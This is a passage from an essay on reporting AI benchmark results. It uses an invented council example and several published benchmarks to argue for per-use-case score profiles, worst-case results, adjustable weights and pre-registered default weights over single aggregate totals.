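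A reader or advocate who sees a profile of 40 results may pick out the one that supports their view. Profiles can also look more detailed than they are. Artificial Analysis publishes separate indices for legal work, healthcare, engineering and economics, but all of them include the same four tests. Those are four of the seven tests in the legal index and four of the five in economics, so a model that does well on them will tend to look good in every field.

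If one model is better for every use case, the buyer can choose it from the separate scores, since it would have the highest total under any weights. Otherwise, the buyer has to decide which uses matter more. Relying on a single total means accepting the weights chosen by whoever calculated it.

### What a useful report contains

An evaluator can give readers both an overall score and a separate score for each use. Suppose a local council tests two models on 100 tasks for each of four uses. The results below are invented, and the margins show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

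| Use case | Council's weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering letters | 0.4 | 90 ± 6 | 84 ± 7 |
| Summarising reports | 0.3 | 82 ± 8 | 80 ± 8 |
| Translating notices | 0.2 | 78 ± 8 | 76 ± 9 |
| Advising on benefits | 0.1 | 50 ± 10 | 78 ± 8 |
| Weighted total | | 81.2 | 80.6 |

A reader who saw only the totals might buy A, although its 0.6-point lead is much smaller than the margin of error, which could be as large as 6 points. The profile shows that the models are close on three uses and that B is far better at advising on benefits. This is why the worst result belongs next to the average. A council that refuses to use a model for any job it gets wrong half the time would reject A for benefits advice, however well it wrote letters.

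Readers should also be able to change the weights. If the council keeps the other three weights in proportion, A leads only while benefits advice has less than about 12 per cent of the total. With equal weights, B leads by 79.5 to 75. A small change in priorities would change the winner, so the evaluator should report that the totals don't clearly favour either model. Epoch already lets readers design their own variant of its index. Ghosh and colleagues go further with a system that ranks models based on a user's query. A biochemist could type "antibodies", and the system would find relevant questions from many benchmarks and rank the models on those.

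Some benchmark makers test how much their rankings depend on the weights, and they often find little effect. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking work, changed the importance of the items in its rubrics and tripled the weight of each category in turn. No model moved by more than one place. *FinTrace* left out each of its nine measures in turn, and at most one of the 78 pairs of models changed order. When *DashArena* (2026), which tests how well models build interactive charts, gave every topic equal weight, only two models swapped places, and their scores had already been too close to separate.

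Each of these benchmarks covers one kind of work, and its tests tend to rank models similarly. Zhang and Hardt's results suggest that rankings combining unrelated uses will be less stable. Even a stable ranking can be based on tests that measure the wrong thing.

If changing the weights alters only part of a ranking, the evaluator can report the part that stays the same. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of how far models adapt their style to a prompt, found that the same four models came top under every scoring rule tested. The order of the top three depended on the rule, with DeepSeek-V3.2 first under the published weights and Gemma-3-27B first on the main measure alone. An evaluator can therefore conclude from this test that those four models lead, but not that DeepSeek-V3.2 is the best.

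Adjustable weights give advocates another way to cherry-pick, because a company can try many combinations and advertise one that puts its model first. An evaluator can make this harder by publishing default weights, with reasons, before seeing the results. Anyone who quotes a total based on different weights should have to state which weights they changed and how far they had to change them to get a different winner.
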